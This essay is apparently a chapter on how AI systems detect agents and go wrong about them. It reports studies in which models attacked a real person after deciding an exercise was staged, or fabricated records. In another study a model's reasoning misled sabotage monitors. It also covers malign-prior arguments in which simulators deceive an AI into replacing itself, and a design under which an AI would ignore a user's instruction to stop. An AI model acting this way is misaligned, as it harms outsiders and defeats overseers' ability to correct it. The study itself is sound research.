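Motivated reasoning does not explain everything either. Among the runs where models continued an attack, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about possible harm to real people. If a model never considers whether someone is real, it can't be acting on a biased conclusion that they aren't. The gap between answers and actions could therefore come partly from inattention, since a direct question makes the model consider something it would otherwise ignore. Anthropic also found no single root cause in its training. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which counts against the simplest theory, that this training directly rewarded it.

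These explanations can work together. Training may have made the model quick to conclude that a situation is staged, while the task made that conclusion convenient. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving a model the same developer's page and a task that succeeds only if the developer is real, such as finding an independent person to review some software. If the model still called the developer a persona, that would suggest a habit or a general bias, whereas accepting the developer as real would suggest motivated reasoning.

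### One mind in place of another

Mythos 5 was right that the exercise had designers, but wrong to think they had invented the developer, who was a real person. A general preference for agent explanations doesn't prevent this hidden-designer error, because the designers and the developer are all agents, as are the fox and the neighbour's dog.

Gemini 3 made a milder version of the same mistake. It didn't deny that Karpathy existed, but it treated him as someone trying to deceive it when he was telling it the date. The same error could harm someone who asks a chatbot about a smell of gas in the kitchen, if the model treats the question as a test and writes its answer to impress a grader instead of telling the person to leave the house.

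Even a sincere belief that the developer was probably fictional would not have justified the attack. Suppose that attacking a real person does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly sparing a fictional one. By the threshold formula for errors of unequal harm, the model should hold back whenever the probability that the person is real exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A model that was 95% sure the developer was fictional would still see a 5% chance that the person was real, which is about fifty times the threshold.

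A model may still attack a target that it recognises as real. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A mistaken belief in a hidden designer can also spread from one AI to another. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack in Anthropic's own incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and so nobody could be harmed.

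### Whether suspicion improves behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether a model that always suspects a test would always behave well. According to Hobbhahn, removing models' awareness of being tested makes them do more covert harm, and adding it makes them do less. But Google DeepMind found that this awareness does not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour.

Its researchers placed Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini manages a clinic's patient records, which have gaps, and must complete them before an audit, which it can do only by making data up. A second model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had recognised the scenario as contrived. When Gemini had clearly recognised this, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

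The purpose that Gemini attributed to the scenario mattered more. It behaved better than usual when it interpreted the scenario as a trap or a test of its ethics, and worse when it interpreted it as a puzzle or a role in a simulation without consequences. Sometimes it mixed these interpretations. In one run, it described the scenario as "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

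Gemini correctly inferred that the scenarios were staged, but was often wrong about what the testers wanted to find out. The gardener in the garden example makes a similar mistake when he correctly blames the fox but thinks it came for the sacking. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its results don't show that how Gemini interpreted a scenario caused its behaviour. Some scenarios might look more like puzzles and also make that behaviour more likely for other reasons.

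Suspicion also makes improvements hard to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. However, Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become more careful about harming outsiders, or they may just have become better at recognising AISI's tests.

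## How a learner that expects agents can be manipulated

Mythos 5 came to think that a real developer was part of a test without anyone tricking it. But once an AI gives weight to whatever looks like an agent, people have a reason to trick it. For example, a household robot might work out what people want from the state of a room, as Shah and colleagues proposed. A landlord who wants to protect an expensive carpet could scuff the floorboards around it before new tenants move in. The robot's reasoning would be sound, but because the landlord faked the evidence, it would wrongly conclude that earlier tenants had gone out of their way to avoid the carpet, and would take the long way round when bringing the new tenants their dinner.

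Worn floorboards are a good clue only while nobody gains by faking them. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to study communication between parties whose interests differ, gives a condition for a clue to stay reliable once fakers know about it:

cost to the genuine < gain from showing the clue < cost to a faker

In an invented example, a council lets an AI decide when bars must stop playing music, and the AI weighs the wishes of everyone who seems to be a resident. Of 1,000 residents with accounts, 600 want quiet and 400 want music. A bar owner then creates 500 more accounts that ask for music, so the AI now counts 900 for music and 600 for quiet.

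Suppose that each account is worth £2 to whoever controls it. Confirming an email address takes a resident a few seconds and costs the owner a penny, so it deters nobody. A £3 fee would keep out both the owner and the residents. A visit to the town hall might take £1 worth of a resident's time, while the owner would have to pay 500 strangers perhaps £10 each to go and pose as residents. Only the visit meets the condition, because it costs a faker more than it costs a resident.

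The condition can fail later even if the clue stays the same. If the council lets the same AI award building permits, an account might be worth £50, and hiring strangers at £10 each would be profitable. A check that works while an AI decides little may therefore stop working as the AI gains influence.

Successful faking makes the learner's likelihood ratio out of date. Suppose 90% of residents' accounts are more than a year old, compared with 3% of fake ones. An account that old then favours a resident by 30 to 1. When the AI starts giving older accounts more weight, the owner of the fakes buys old accounts until 60% of the fake accounts are that old, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If the AI keeps using 30, it has an agent bias, even though its estimates were accurate when its engineers trained it. A learner that has an agent bias from the start is also easier to fool, because it needs fewer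 signs of a person before it concludes that one is there.

People can also plant text that poses as an instruction from someone with authority, in the hope that an AI reading it will obey.

### Who is behind an account

Search engines learn from what people click on, and AI companies train models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Automated accounts could distort both. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem on Moltbook, a social network where every user is an AI agent and people take part only by configuring one. They asked whether an observer can tell if an agent wrote a post on its own initiative or because its owner told it to.

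They argue that nobody can tell from a single post whether an agent acted alone, because its owner could have privately instructed it to write anything it might write by itself. Their one exception is an agent that responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could type instructions, since it probably acted alone.

The argument rules out certainty, but posts can still be evidence, because one possible explanation may make a post much more likely than another does. An agent that praises its owner's company in the same words every morning could be doing so spontaneously, but few observers would think that likely.

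Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured how learning from such accounts affects a model. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the network's first 12 days. They ranked the agents by five signs of good standing, including a confirmed email address, a verified link to an owner and a reputation score. They then trained a model to predict upvotes and gradually replaced agents from the top 40% of the ranking with agents from the bottom 40%.

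When the low-ranked agents made up half of the training data, the model's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell from 0.640 to 0.586. The researchers describe this as a loss of 8.5%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 0.140 to 0.086, a loss of nearly 40%.

Low-ranked agents are not necessarily fake, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones were following orders. The result shows only that a model can get worse when it learns from low-ranked agents. It may also understate the effect of a deliberate attack, since the bar owner's 500 accounts would change the AI's answer to one question about music but might hardly affect its average accuracy.

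Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest using such signs to filter training data, since groups of agents differ even when nobody can classify an individual post. That should work until people have enough reason to evade the filter. A confirmed email address counted for a quarter of the ranking, and getting one costs almost nothing.

### Agents that pass for devices

Sometimes an agent gains by looking like a device. Suppose an exchange watches for traders who manipulate prices. A trader could sell the same number of shares at ten o'clock every morning, as a pension fund's software might, until the exchange stops paying attention. The trader could then sell far more on a day when the ten o'clock price settles a large contract.

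A bias toward agent explanations gives little protection against an agent that imitates a device, because the agent can keep supplying misleading evidence until it outweighs the bias. In Orseau and colleagues' maze, a triangle that wants the red balloon could first go round a small square four times. By then, even the learner that multiplied the odds of an agent by 1,024 would take the triangle for a device.

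The triangle gets the balloon later because of its disguise, so an observer could test for a disguise by offering the balloon only briefly. A device would keep moving around its square, while the triangle would have to give up either the balloon or the disguise.

An agent can also escape notice without trying to. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes a measure of agency that rewards a system for serving some goal well and penalises complicated goals. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the description of a system's behaviour that contribute to its agency. A reader objected that a program which simply searches for the best action can be very short, so with enough computing time it could pursue its goal with great skill and still score low. Kosoy agreed, and said that a realistic version would have to take computing time into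 account.

Other people can also make a person look like a device. Call-centre workers who must read from a script always give the same reply to the same question. An AI that heard only the calls might treat the workers as part of the telephone system and ignore their wishes.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

The landlord, the bar owner and the trader all had to show the learner something. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents that appear only in a learner's hypotheses might also influence it. Kosoy has said that the idea sounds absurd at first but becomes more convincing the more she thinks about it.

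The argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which is an idealised version of the preference for simple explanations. Every computer program that outputs a string of symbols counts as a hypothesis, and a program that is K bits long gets a weight of 2^(−K). The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that output it:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−K(p)), summed over every program p that outputs x

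After seeing 0101, a learner predicts the next symbol by comparing the total weight of the programs that output 01010 with the total for 01011. A program's running time doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the learner is predicting what a camera will record. The obvious program contains the laws of physics and a "bridge rule" that locates this camera in the universe and reads its pixels. The laws may be short, but the bridge rule is long because the laws don't single out one camera on one planet.

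Other short programs describe quite different universes, some of which would contain intelligent life. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, to estimate how short such a program could be. In the most favourable programming language, the rules take about 6 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern from which intelligence would evolve takes 8, and an instruction to read one cell at certain times takes 2. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

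The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that its laws are simple. They could infer that their universe has a large weight in the universal prior, and so affects the predictions of any learner elsewhere that uses that prior. If they wanted to influence our universe, they could simulate it, find the camera, and copy what it records into cells in their own universe that are easy to describe. The program "run this universe and read these cells" would then correctly predict what the camera records. Xu compares this with a programming language so clumsy that the shortest way to write most programs is to start up a better language inside it.

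This program is a simulation hypothesis, and its bridge rule is short because the inhabitants chose the cells to make it short. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy supposes that this saves a hundred bits. The simulation hypothesis would then start with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the obvious program. More footage from the camera would not reduce this lead, because both programs predict the footage equally well.

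The inhabitants can then wait for an important decision and change what they write. In Kosoy's example, they make the learner, an AI, predict that something horrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a different AI, one that does what they want. The AI would eventually have found out that the prediction is false, but it replaces itself first.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for years and then deceives need not be longer than one that is always correct, because nobody has to write the deception into it. The program contains only the laws of a universe, whose inhabitants decide for themselves when to deceive.

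They can also concentrate on the learners that matter to them. Xu guesses that only between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits them, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, they could multiply their weight in those decisions by a billion to a trillion, a gain of another 30 to 40 bits.

If the argument is right, a learner can come to believe in a hidden designer without any sign of one, not even a misleading file or a wrong date, because the bias is entirely in its prior.

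### Whether the simulators could succeed

Simulating other universes would use resources that the inhabitants could spend on things they value directly. Xu replies that a single effort might give them influence over many universes, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. Christiano adds that the inhabitants could use fewer resources on average by leaving the decision to chance. If they go ahead with a probability of only 1%, their program loses about 7 bits of weight, which is small compared with a lead of a hundred bits.

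They would also have to match the real data. Xu concedes that this takes more resources if a decision depends on precise historical details. A street camera records every passing bus, and one extra bus could refute the simulation. Even small errors add up. Suppose the simulators give each frame that occurs 90% of the probability that the physics program gives it. They lose about 0.15 bits per frame, so a hundred-bit lead disappears after about 660 frames. To keep the lead, they would have to predict almost as well as the true laws of physics, probably by running those laws.

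*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* doubts that the inhabitants could send anything. In the standard mathematical model, a program does its work on some tapes and writes its output on another, which has no effect on the work tapes. Inhabitants of the work tapes could learn everything about their own world without learning what reaches the output. In one small example, there are 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, or 3^80 combinations. A random guess at all 80 would carry a penalty of about 127 bits.

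Christiano replies that the ordinary hypothesis faces a similar penalty. Few output rules happen to read one particular camera, whose builder gave no thought to how the universe might be computed. The inhabitants can build signals that many different rules would pick up, such as star-sized patterns of matter or events of unprecedented energy, and can try many of these at once. They only have to do better than a randomly placed camera. This seems a good answer if the inhabitants are trying to get their signals read, although Christiano accepts that arriving late in their universe's history puts them at a disadvantage, because by then much more is happening that a rule might read instead.

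The *Response* also questions whether the inhabitants would want to deceive the learner. If they think they exist only because the learner is using their output, they might fear that a wrong prediction would end their world. The *Response* guesses that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output would be trying to survive rather than to deceive. But if one in 32 still deceives, this weakens the argument by only 5 bits.

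A program without any inhabitants might do the same job by searching directly for data that someone is using to make an important decision, then predicting those data honestly. The *Response* guesses that this search and a search for the inhabitants' signals differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits. A ten-bit difference changes a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so it decides which program has more influence on the prediction, but nobody knows how to measure the difference.

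Different groups of simulators might want different things, so their influences might cancel out. Xu thinks this is unlikely, because a universe's weight falls so steeply with the length of its description that one simple universe may dominate any given decision.

The most important objection for real AI systems is about computing time. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a program can simulate only learners that use some practical substitute. But a practical learner doesn't have time to run a program that simulates whole galaxies to predict what one camera records. It would favour fast programs, and would therefore give very little weight to the inhabitants' universe. On this view, the inhabitants can't influence the priors that learners actually use, even though they can influence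 the universal prior.

A commenter on this post compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts who advise a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust and exploit that without building a copy of the government. The commenter also notes that people accept theories of physics that would take enormous amounts of computing to run, so useful reasoning does not always favour speed. The post's author answers that an idealisation can leave out what matters. For example, a model of air that ignores the thin layer next to a wing is accurate almost everywhere, but it gets the forces on the wing wrong.

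Penalising slow programs may be a sensible precaution, but only if the penalty also covers the planning that agents do, as Orseau and colleagues warned.

### A forecaster that thinks it is simulated

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the danger does not depend on the universal prior. In the paper's example, people in a dispute with an alien civilisation consult an honest, superintelligent forecasting AI. They ask whether, ten years from now, their president is more likely to approve of having gone to war or of having given in to the aliens' demands.

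Any normal calculation would favor war. But the AI reasons that such a moment takes little computing power to simulate, so for every real case there may be millions of simulated ones. It also judges that simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's, so simulators would show a contented president to any AI that recommended giving in and an unhappy one to any AI that recommended war. The AI concludes that giving in is more likely to lead to approval, so it recommends giving in.

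A farmer whose land now belongs to the aliens has good reason to disagree, because nobody who only wanted to mislead a forecasting AI would bother to simulate the farmer's life in detail. The AI answers that, as far as it can tell, the farmer may consist only of the one sentence it just heard.

The suggested remedy is to weigh each case by both its probability and its stakes. Suppose there are a thousand simulated copies of the AI and one real one, and the real one's decision affects a million times as much as each copy's. The real case then carries 99.9% of the weight, even though the AI is almost certainly in a simulation.

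The remedy works only if the AI already knows what matters. An AI that is still learning people's goals by watching them might decide that whoever runs the simulation controls those people, and that their true wishes are the simulators' wishes. Inverse reinforcement learning would then give it the simulators' goals instead of the users'.

The post concedes that this probably won't matter in practice in the near or medium term, and that there are more ordinary reasons to be careful with a forecasting AI. That seems right. The argument shows that a very capable learner could reach a disastrous conclusion by following a reasonable-looking rule, but it doesn't show that any existing system is close to doing so.

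### PreDCA

Kosoy's plan for dealing with simulators is also meant to find people and their goals. She called it PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames it Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation, and describes it as still informal.

PreDCA depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. An infra-Bayesian learner works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one in the set. Each hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, without a privileged observer. The AI knows its own source code, searches the hypothetical universe for places where that code is running, and expects to see whatever the code receives there. Because the AI finds itself by searching, it should not need a long bridge rule, and the hypothesis of an ordinary universe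 should no longer start with a hundred-bit penalty.

The AI decides whether a universe is running a certain program by checking whether that universe would look different if the program gave a different output. For example, if a different output would have made a robot turn left instead of right, something in the universe is running that program.

The AI then has to decide which of the running programs are agents. It gives each program G a score for each possible goal U:

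score = −log₂ P(a random policy serves U at least as well as G does) − K(U)

The first part is the measure of intelligence on which a thermostat could score higher than a person. The second part, K(U), is a penalty equal to the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal. Without this penalty, a table would appear to be a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to be exactly as it is.

The same score helps the AI choose between goals. Suppose a shopper takes four items from a basket of twenty, and they are the only red ones. If the goal is "take red things", a random shopper would do as well once in 4,845 tries. If the goal is to take exactly these four items in exactly this order, a random shopper would succeed once in 116,280 tries, so the real shopper looks 24 times as skilful under this goal. But if this goal takes 20 more bits to describe, its score falls by a factor of about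 a million, and "take red things" comes out about 44,000 times as probable.

With the agents identified, PreDCA goes through each hypothesis in three stages.

1. Detection. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have acted in some way that would have prevented the AI from existing. The AI's programmers are precursors, and so is anyone who could have unplugged the computer before they finished.
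2. Classification. The AI checks whether any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If it finds one, it discards the whole hypothesis as a probable malign simulation. Simulators fail this check because they could have chosen not to run the simulation.
3. Assistance. In the hypotheses that remain, the AI works out which precursors are human and what they want, combines their goals, and pursues the result.

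The AI can pick the "nearest" precursor so that it serves its user instead of everyone who ever lived. This is roughly the agent that the AI's earliest outputs reach first and whose actions reach the AI soonest. Kosoy warns that a cleverly arranged simulation might put a malign agent in that position.

The AI considers only what its precursors wanted before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing people's wishes afterward.

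### A filter that needs a good detector

PreDCA uses agency detection to protect the AI from imaginary agents, so a mistake by the detector can undo the protection. If the detector misses the simulators or mistakes them for humans, the AI keeps considering the hypothesis that they exist.

The effect of failing to filter out some simulations depends on how probable the AI considered simulations before filtering. Suppose the AI gives the ordinary universe a probability of 10% and malign simulations 90%, and its filter removes all but 5% of the simulations by weight. The remaining simulations have a weight of 4.5%, compared with 10% for the ordinary universe, so the AI puts the chance of a simulation at 31%. If the ordinary universe started at only 0.1%, the same filter would leave the AI 98% sure that it was in a simulation. A filter alone could never overcome a lead of 2^100, so the plan also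 requires the outside view of the universe to remove most of that lead.

False alarms are also dangerous, because if the AI mistakes something harmless in its own past for a malign agent, it discards the true hypothesis and is left with false ones. For example, a loose test might count evolution, which produced the programmers, as an agent that is neither human nor animal. Kosoy wants the classifier to label such things "irrelevant", but a bias toward seeing agents would make this error more likely.

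The classifier is one of the weaknesses Kosoy acknowledges. It might use agents' scores, the computing resources available to them, a rough model of the human brain, and whatever is known about other AIs. But she has no concrete plan for building it, and thinks doing so will require help from outside computer science.

Another weakness is the definition of a precursor. If a hypothesis specifies that Maria built the AI, then supposing that she didn't contradicts it, and the calculation has no meaningful answer. The test could then fail to detect the AI's own builder. Kosoy suggests also looking at vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open what Maria did, and says the definition needs more mathematical work.

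Kosoy also expects the AI to stop deferring to people once it is confident it has identified them and their goals. If a user told it to stop but it calculated that the user's earlier goals favoured continuing, it would ignore the instruction. She thinks better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reduce this danger.

Another problem was that the underlying theory only allowed an AI to have goals under which additional computation never makes things worse. Under such goals, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, but many people think some fates are worse than death. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

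Finding where a person begins and ends is also difficult. Kosoy asks whether a person's outputs are muscle movements or signals at the edge of the brain, and whether silent thoughts count. If engineers attach sensors to someone's muscles, an AI might learn to serve whatever moves the sensors. PreDCA is meant to avoid this by looking for the computation the person carries out, wherever it happens.

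### If the user would have to agree

Kosoy has suggested that PreDCA might be safe even without a filter. She conjectures that an AI and its user would reach compatible beliefs if they lived in the same universe, could each see what the other saw, had similar priors, and did not treat their own position as special. Her idea resembles Aumann's agreement theorem, which states that rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree.

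A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed copy of the user. The user would then have as much reason as the AI to believe in the simulation. Since the user has no good reason to believe in malign simulators, the AI shouldn't believe in them either.

The forecaster and the farmer show where this could fail. The forecaster thought the farmer was hardly there, and a simulation that contained only a crude sketch of the user would not give the AI and the user the same evidence. Kosoy recognises this gap. She also says the theorem might require the AI and the user to want similar things already, in which case it would assume much of what it is supposed to deliver.

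Another possibility is to rule out simulators from the start. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study which simple laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the inhabitants would tend to want, and what resources they would have. Engineers might use the results to give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Kosoy thinks this could be very difficult in practice. The research could also be dangerous, because someone who understood potential simulators well enough might become vulnerable to blackmail by them.

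Part of the difficulty is specifying which hypotheses to exclude. Excluding every universe that contains simulated people would exclude our own as soon as someone here ran such a simulation. Excluding hypotheses in which the AI itself is in a simulation would be wrong whenever developers tested it in one. If the AI gave the excluded hypotheses a prior of zero, it could never correct the mistake.

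### Erased and faked evidence

Some critics think PreDCA leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A real AI can't examine every hypothesis, so it needs a search procedure to choose which ones to consider. Something with its own goals might develop inside that procedure and steer the search, without appearing as an agent in any hypothesis. Kosoy answers that the AI would use an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of finding the right hypothesis. Her critics reply that this assumes the guarantee they were asking for.

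They also worry that someone could destroy evidence of the past or plant false evidence, as the landlord did with the floorboards. PreDCA learns what people wanted before the AI existed, but the AI can't observe that period directly. It has to reconstruct it from photographs, purchases and the way people have arranged their houses.

Defenders of the plan expect a sufficiently capable AI to see through this, because events leave so many connected traces. Their argument works better against forged evidence than destroyed evidence. A forged diary must agree with letters, bank records and neighbours' memories, so each source the AI checks makes the forgery harder, but someone who burns the diary and the letters has nothing to keep consistent. One critic notes that a large enough explosion might destroy more evidence than the AI could recover from other sources, and asks whether anyone can put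 a limit on the loss.

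## How to calibrate a preference for agents

Most systems that look for agents will never have to deal with simulators or erased history. They are more likely to misjudge how common agents are, which is also the easiest mistake to measure and correct.

Suppose sensors in a warehouse register 1,000 movements at night. People cause 20 of them, while draughts, heating pipes and settling boxes cause the other 980. A detector reports a person for 90% of the movements that people cause and for 10% of the rest. That makes 18 true reports and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its reports are right.

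A report is nine times as likely if a person is there, so a learner that starts from even odds will claim 90% after every report. It has read the evidence correctly and only its prior is wrong. Fixing this doesn't take new sensors or more training:

correct odds = stated odds × (true prior odds / assumed prior odds)

Here the stated odds are 9 to 1, the true prior odds are 20 to 980, and the assumed prior odds are 1 to 1. The correct odds are 9 × 20/980, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of about 16%.

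The correction needs a base rate that fits the case, and the average for the whole building may not. If 200 of the movements happen near the loading door and people cause 15 of those, a report from the door is right 42% of the time and a report from anywhere else only 5%. A learner that assigned a 16% probability to every report would be calibrated on average, but its estimates would be too low at the door and too high elsewhere.

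### Scoring the learner

A reliability table groups cases by the probability that the learner stated and shows how often a person was really there. For the learner that starts from even odds, it looks like this:

| Stated probability of a person | Movements | Caused by people | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (detector reports a person) | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| 10% (detector stays silent) | 884 | 2 | 0.2% |

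Both stated probabilities are far too high, which suggests that the prior is too high. If the 90% had been too high and the 10% too low, the more likely fault would have been overconfidence in the detector.

The table doesn't show whether a learner is any use, since someone who says 2% every time is perfectly calibrated. A proper scoring rule measures calibration and usefulness together. It is "proper" because a learner gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. One example is the Brier score, the average of

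(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if a person was there and 0 if not, and lower is better. If the true chance is 16% and the learner states q, its expected penalty is 0.16(1 − q)² + 0.84q², which is smallest when q is 0.16.

The learner with an even-odds prior scores 0.090, worse than the 0.020 it would get by ignoring its sensors and saying 2% every time. With the corrected prior, its score improves to 0.017. Accuracy is not a proper score, and it would favour a program that always answers "nobody", because that answer is right 98% of the time.

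The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a learner assigned a 1% probability to a person turning up and one does, the penalty is 0.980. If it assigned 0.1%, the penalty is 0.998. Under the logarithmic score, which is −log₂ of the probability assigned to what happened, the penalties are 6.6 and 10 bits, so it suits rare agents better. It also gives an infinite penalty to a learner that assigned zero probability to something that then happened.

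### Learning the prior from labelled cases

A learner can estimate the base rate from cases where somebody has established the truth. The counting rule that Orseau and colleagues' learner uses works here too. For k people in n movements, it gives

estimated rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

If 20 of 1,000 movements were people, the rule gives an estimate of 2.1%. If none of 50 were, it gives 1.9% rather than zero, so later evidence can still change the estimate. With no cases at all it gives 50%, the same assumption that caused the original problem. The estimate for a new warehouse should therefore start from the records of similar warehouses.

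When agents are rare, estimating how often they occur takes many labeled examples. If people caused 2 of 100 labeled movements, the true rate could plausibly be about 0.2–7%. If they caused 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to 1.2–3.1%.

The choice of cases matters even more. Suppose guards investigate only the 116 reports and the learner treats those as a sample of all movements. It will estimate that people cause 16% of movements, eight times the true rate, and after the next report it will estimate a 62% chance that a person caused the movement. To avoid this, the guards also need to check a random sample of the movements that the detector did not report.

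### Rivals, including "none of these"

A good base rate doesn't help if the true explanation isn't among those being compared. Orseau and colleagues' learner compares goals with reflexes, but some things fit neither, so the comparison should also include chance. Suppose a system can move in four directions, and chance gives each a probability of 1/4. Any particular sequence of ten moves then has a probability of about one in a million. If the best available goal gives each of the actual moves a probability of only 1/5, it makes the sequence about nine times less likely than chance does, but a learner that compared only goals would still pick it.

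Explanations that nobody has thought of are harder to include, because "none of these" makes no predictions. Roboticists include them indirectly through β, the number in the noisy-rationality formula that measures how reliably a person chooses better actions over worse ones. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, reinterpret β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. When the person's movements look irrational, the model is probably wrong about what they are doing.

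In an invented example, a robot's model assumes that a woman is walking to a door. If the model is good (β = 3), she steps towards the door 95% of the time and aside 5% of the time. If it is useless (β = 0), the two steps are equally likely. The robot starts by giving both values of β equal probability, so it gives a step towards the door a probability of 73%. When she steps aside, the probability that the model is useless rises to 91%, and the probability that her next step is towards the door falls to 54%. The robot hasn't detected the puddle she is avoiding, but it leaves her more room because its prediction is now less certain.

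Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared a drone that kept updating β with one that always trusted its model and one that hardly ever did. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that updated β kept further away from them and arrived sooner than the others. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded beforehand, nobody could react to the drone.

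*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to learning what people want. A robot arm carried a cup and could consider three things a person might care about: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The robot estimated β for each combination. If β was low for all of them, the robot had reason to conclude that the person cared about something else.

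Twelve people showed the arm how to move. When they were keeping the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the right preference. When they were keeping it away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, β was low for every preference. In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. If a push concerned something the robot could not represent, a robot that estimated β learned fewer wrong lessons than one that took every push at face value. If the push concerned something it could represent, the two did equally well. Estimating β helped keep the robot from learning false preferences, but it didn't teach the robot what people wanted in the cases it could not represent.

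To interpret β, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how β was distributed for pushes that the robot's list could explain and for those it couldn't. They learned only the likelihoods from these labelled cases and kept even prior odds. If a certain β is four times as likely for a push the robot can't explain, even odds give an 80% probability that the push is outside its list. If only 5% of pushes really are outside the list, the correct probability is 17%.

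The method fails when a wrong explanation happens to fit the data. When people started from a different position, keeping the cup away from their bodies sometimes also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A low β therefore can't be the only protection against seeing agents where there are none, since the pot that the wind always rolls to the fence gets a high β.

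*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes another way to notice a bad list. The robot starts with a large set of possible objectives, and each human correction removes those that conflict with it. If the set never contained the right objective, the robot can detect the failure.

A single β also doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. If someone's demonstrations always keep a mug upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, the β for distance from the laptop is low. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. The demonstrations don't show which, so the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

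In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the new demonstrations slightly improved the learned reward when the robot named the feature, but made it slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations or first showed people what it had learned so far. Merker and colleagues call the question an intervention because it changes what the person attends to, and so produces evidence that the robot would not get by watching.

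### Changing what actions lead to

An experimenter can test for agency by changing what a system's actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. Kenton and colleagues define agents by this kind of adaptation, and *Discovering Agents* turns the definition into a procedure. Asking the system questions is not a reliable test, because a thermostat can't answer and a chatbot will answer whether or not it is an agent.

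In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It chooses left or right, and lands where it meant to 75% of the time. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the chance of getting it is

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

The mouse goes right. But a clockwork mouse that always goes right would also get the cheese 70% of the time, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets both mice try repeatedly, the real mouse learns to go left and gets back to 70%, while the clockwork mouse keeps going right and drops to 30%.

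The procedure first separates what happens on one run (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets cheese) from the rules behind those events (the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be).

1. Change one rule at a time while holding the others fixed, and record which rules respond. The mouse's policy responds to where the cheese tends to be. It also responds to the ice, because a mouse that slipped 75% of the time would do better to aim left.
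2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse lands, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so it counts as the goal.
3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice leads to. If the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses, its policy should stop responding to the cheese. If so, the choice counts as a decision.

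The procedure labels the real mouse an agent that chooses a direction to get cheese. For the clockwork mouse, nothing responds at step 1, so the procedure finds no agent.

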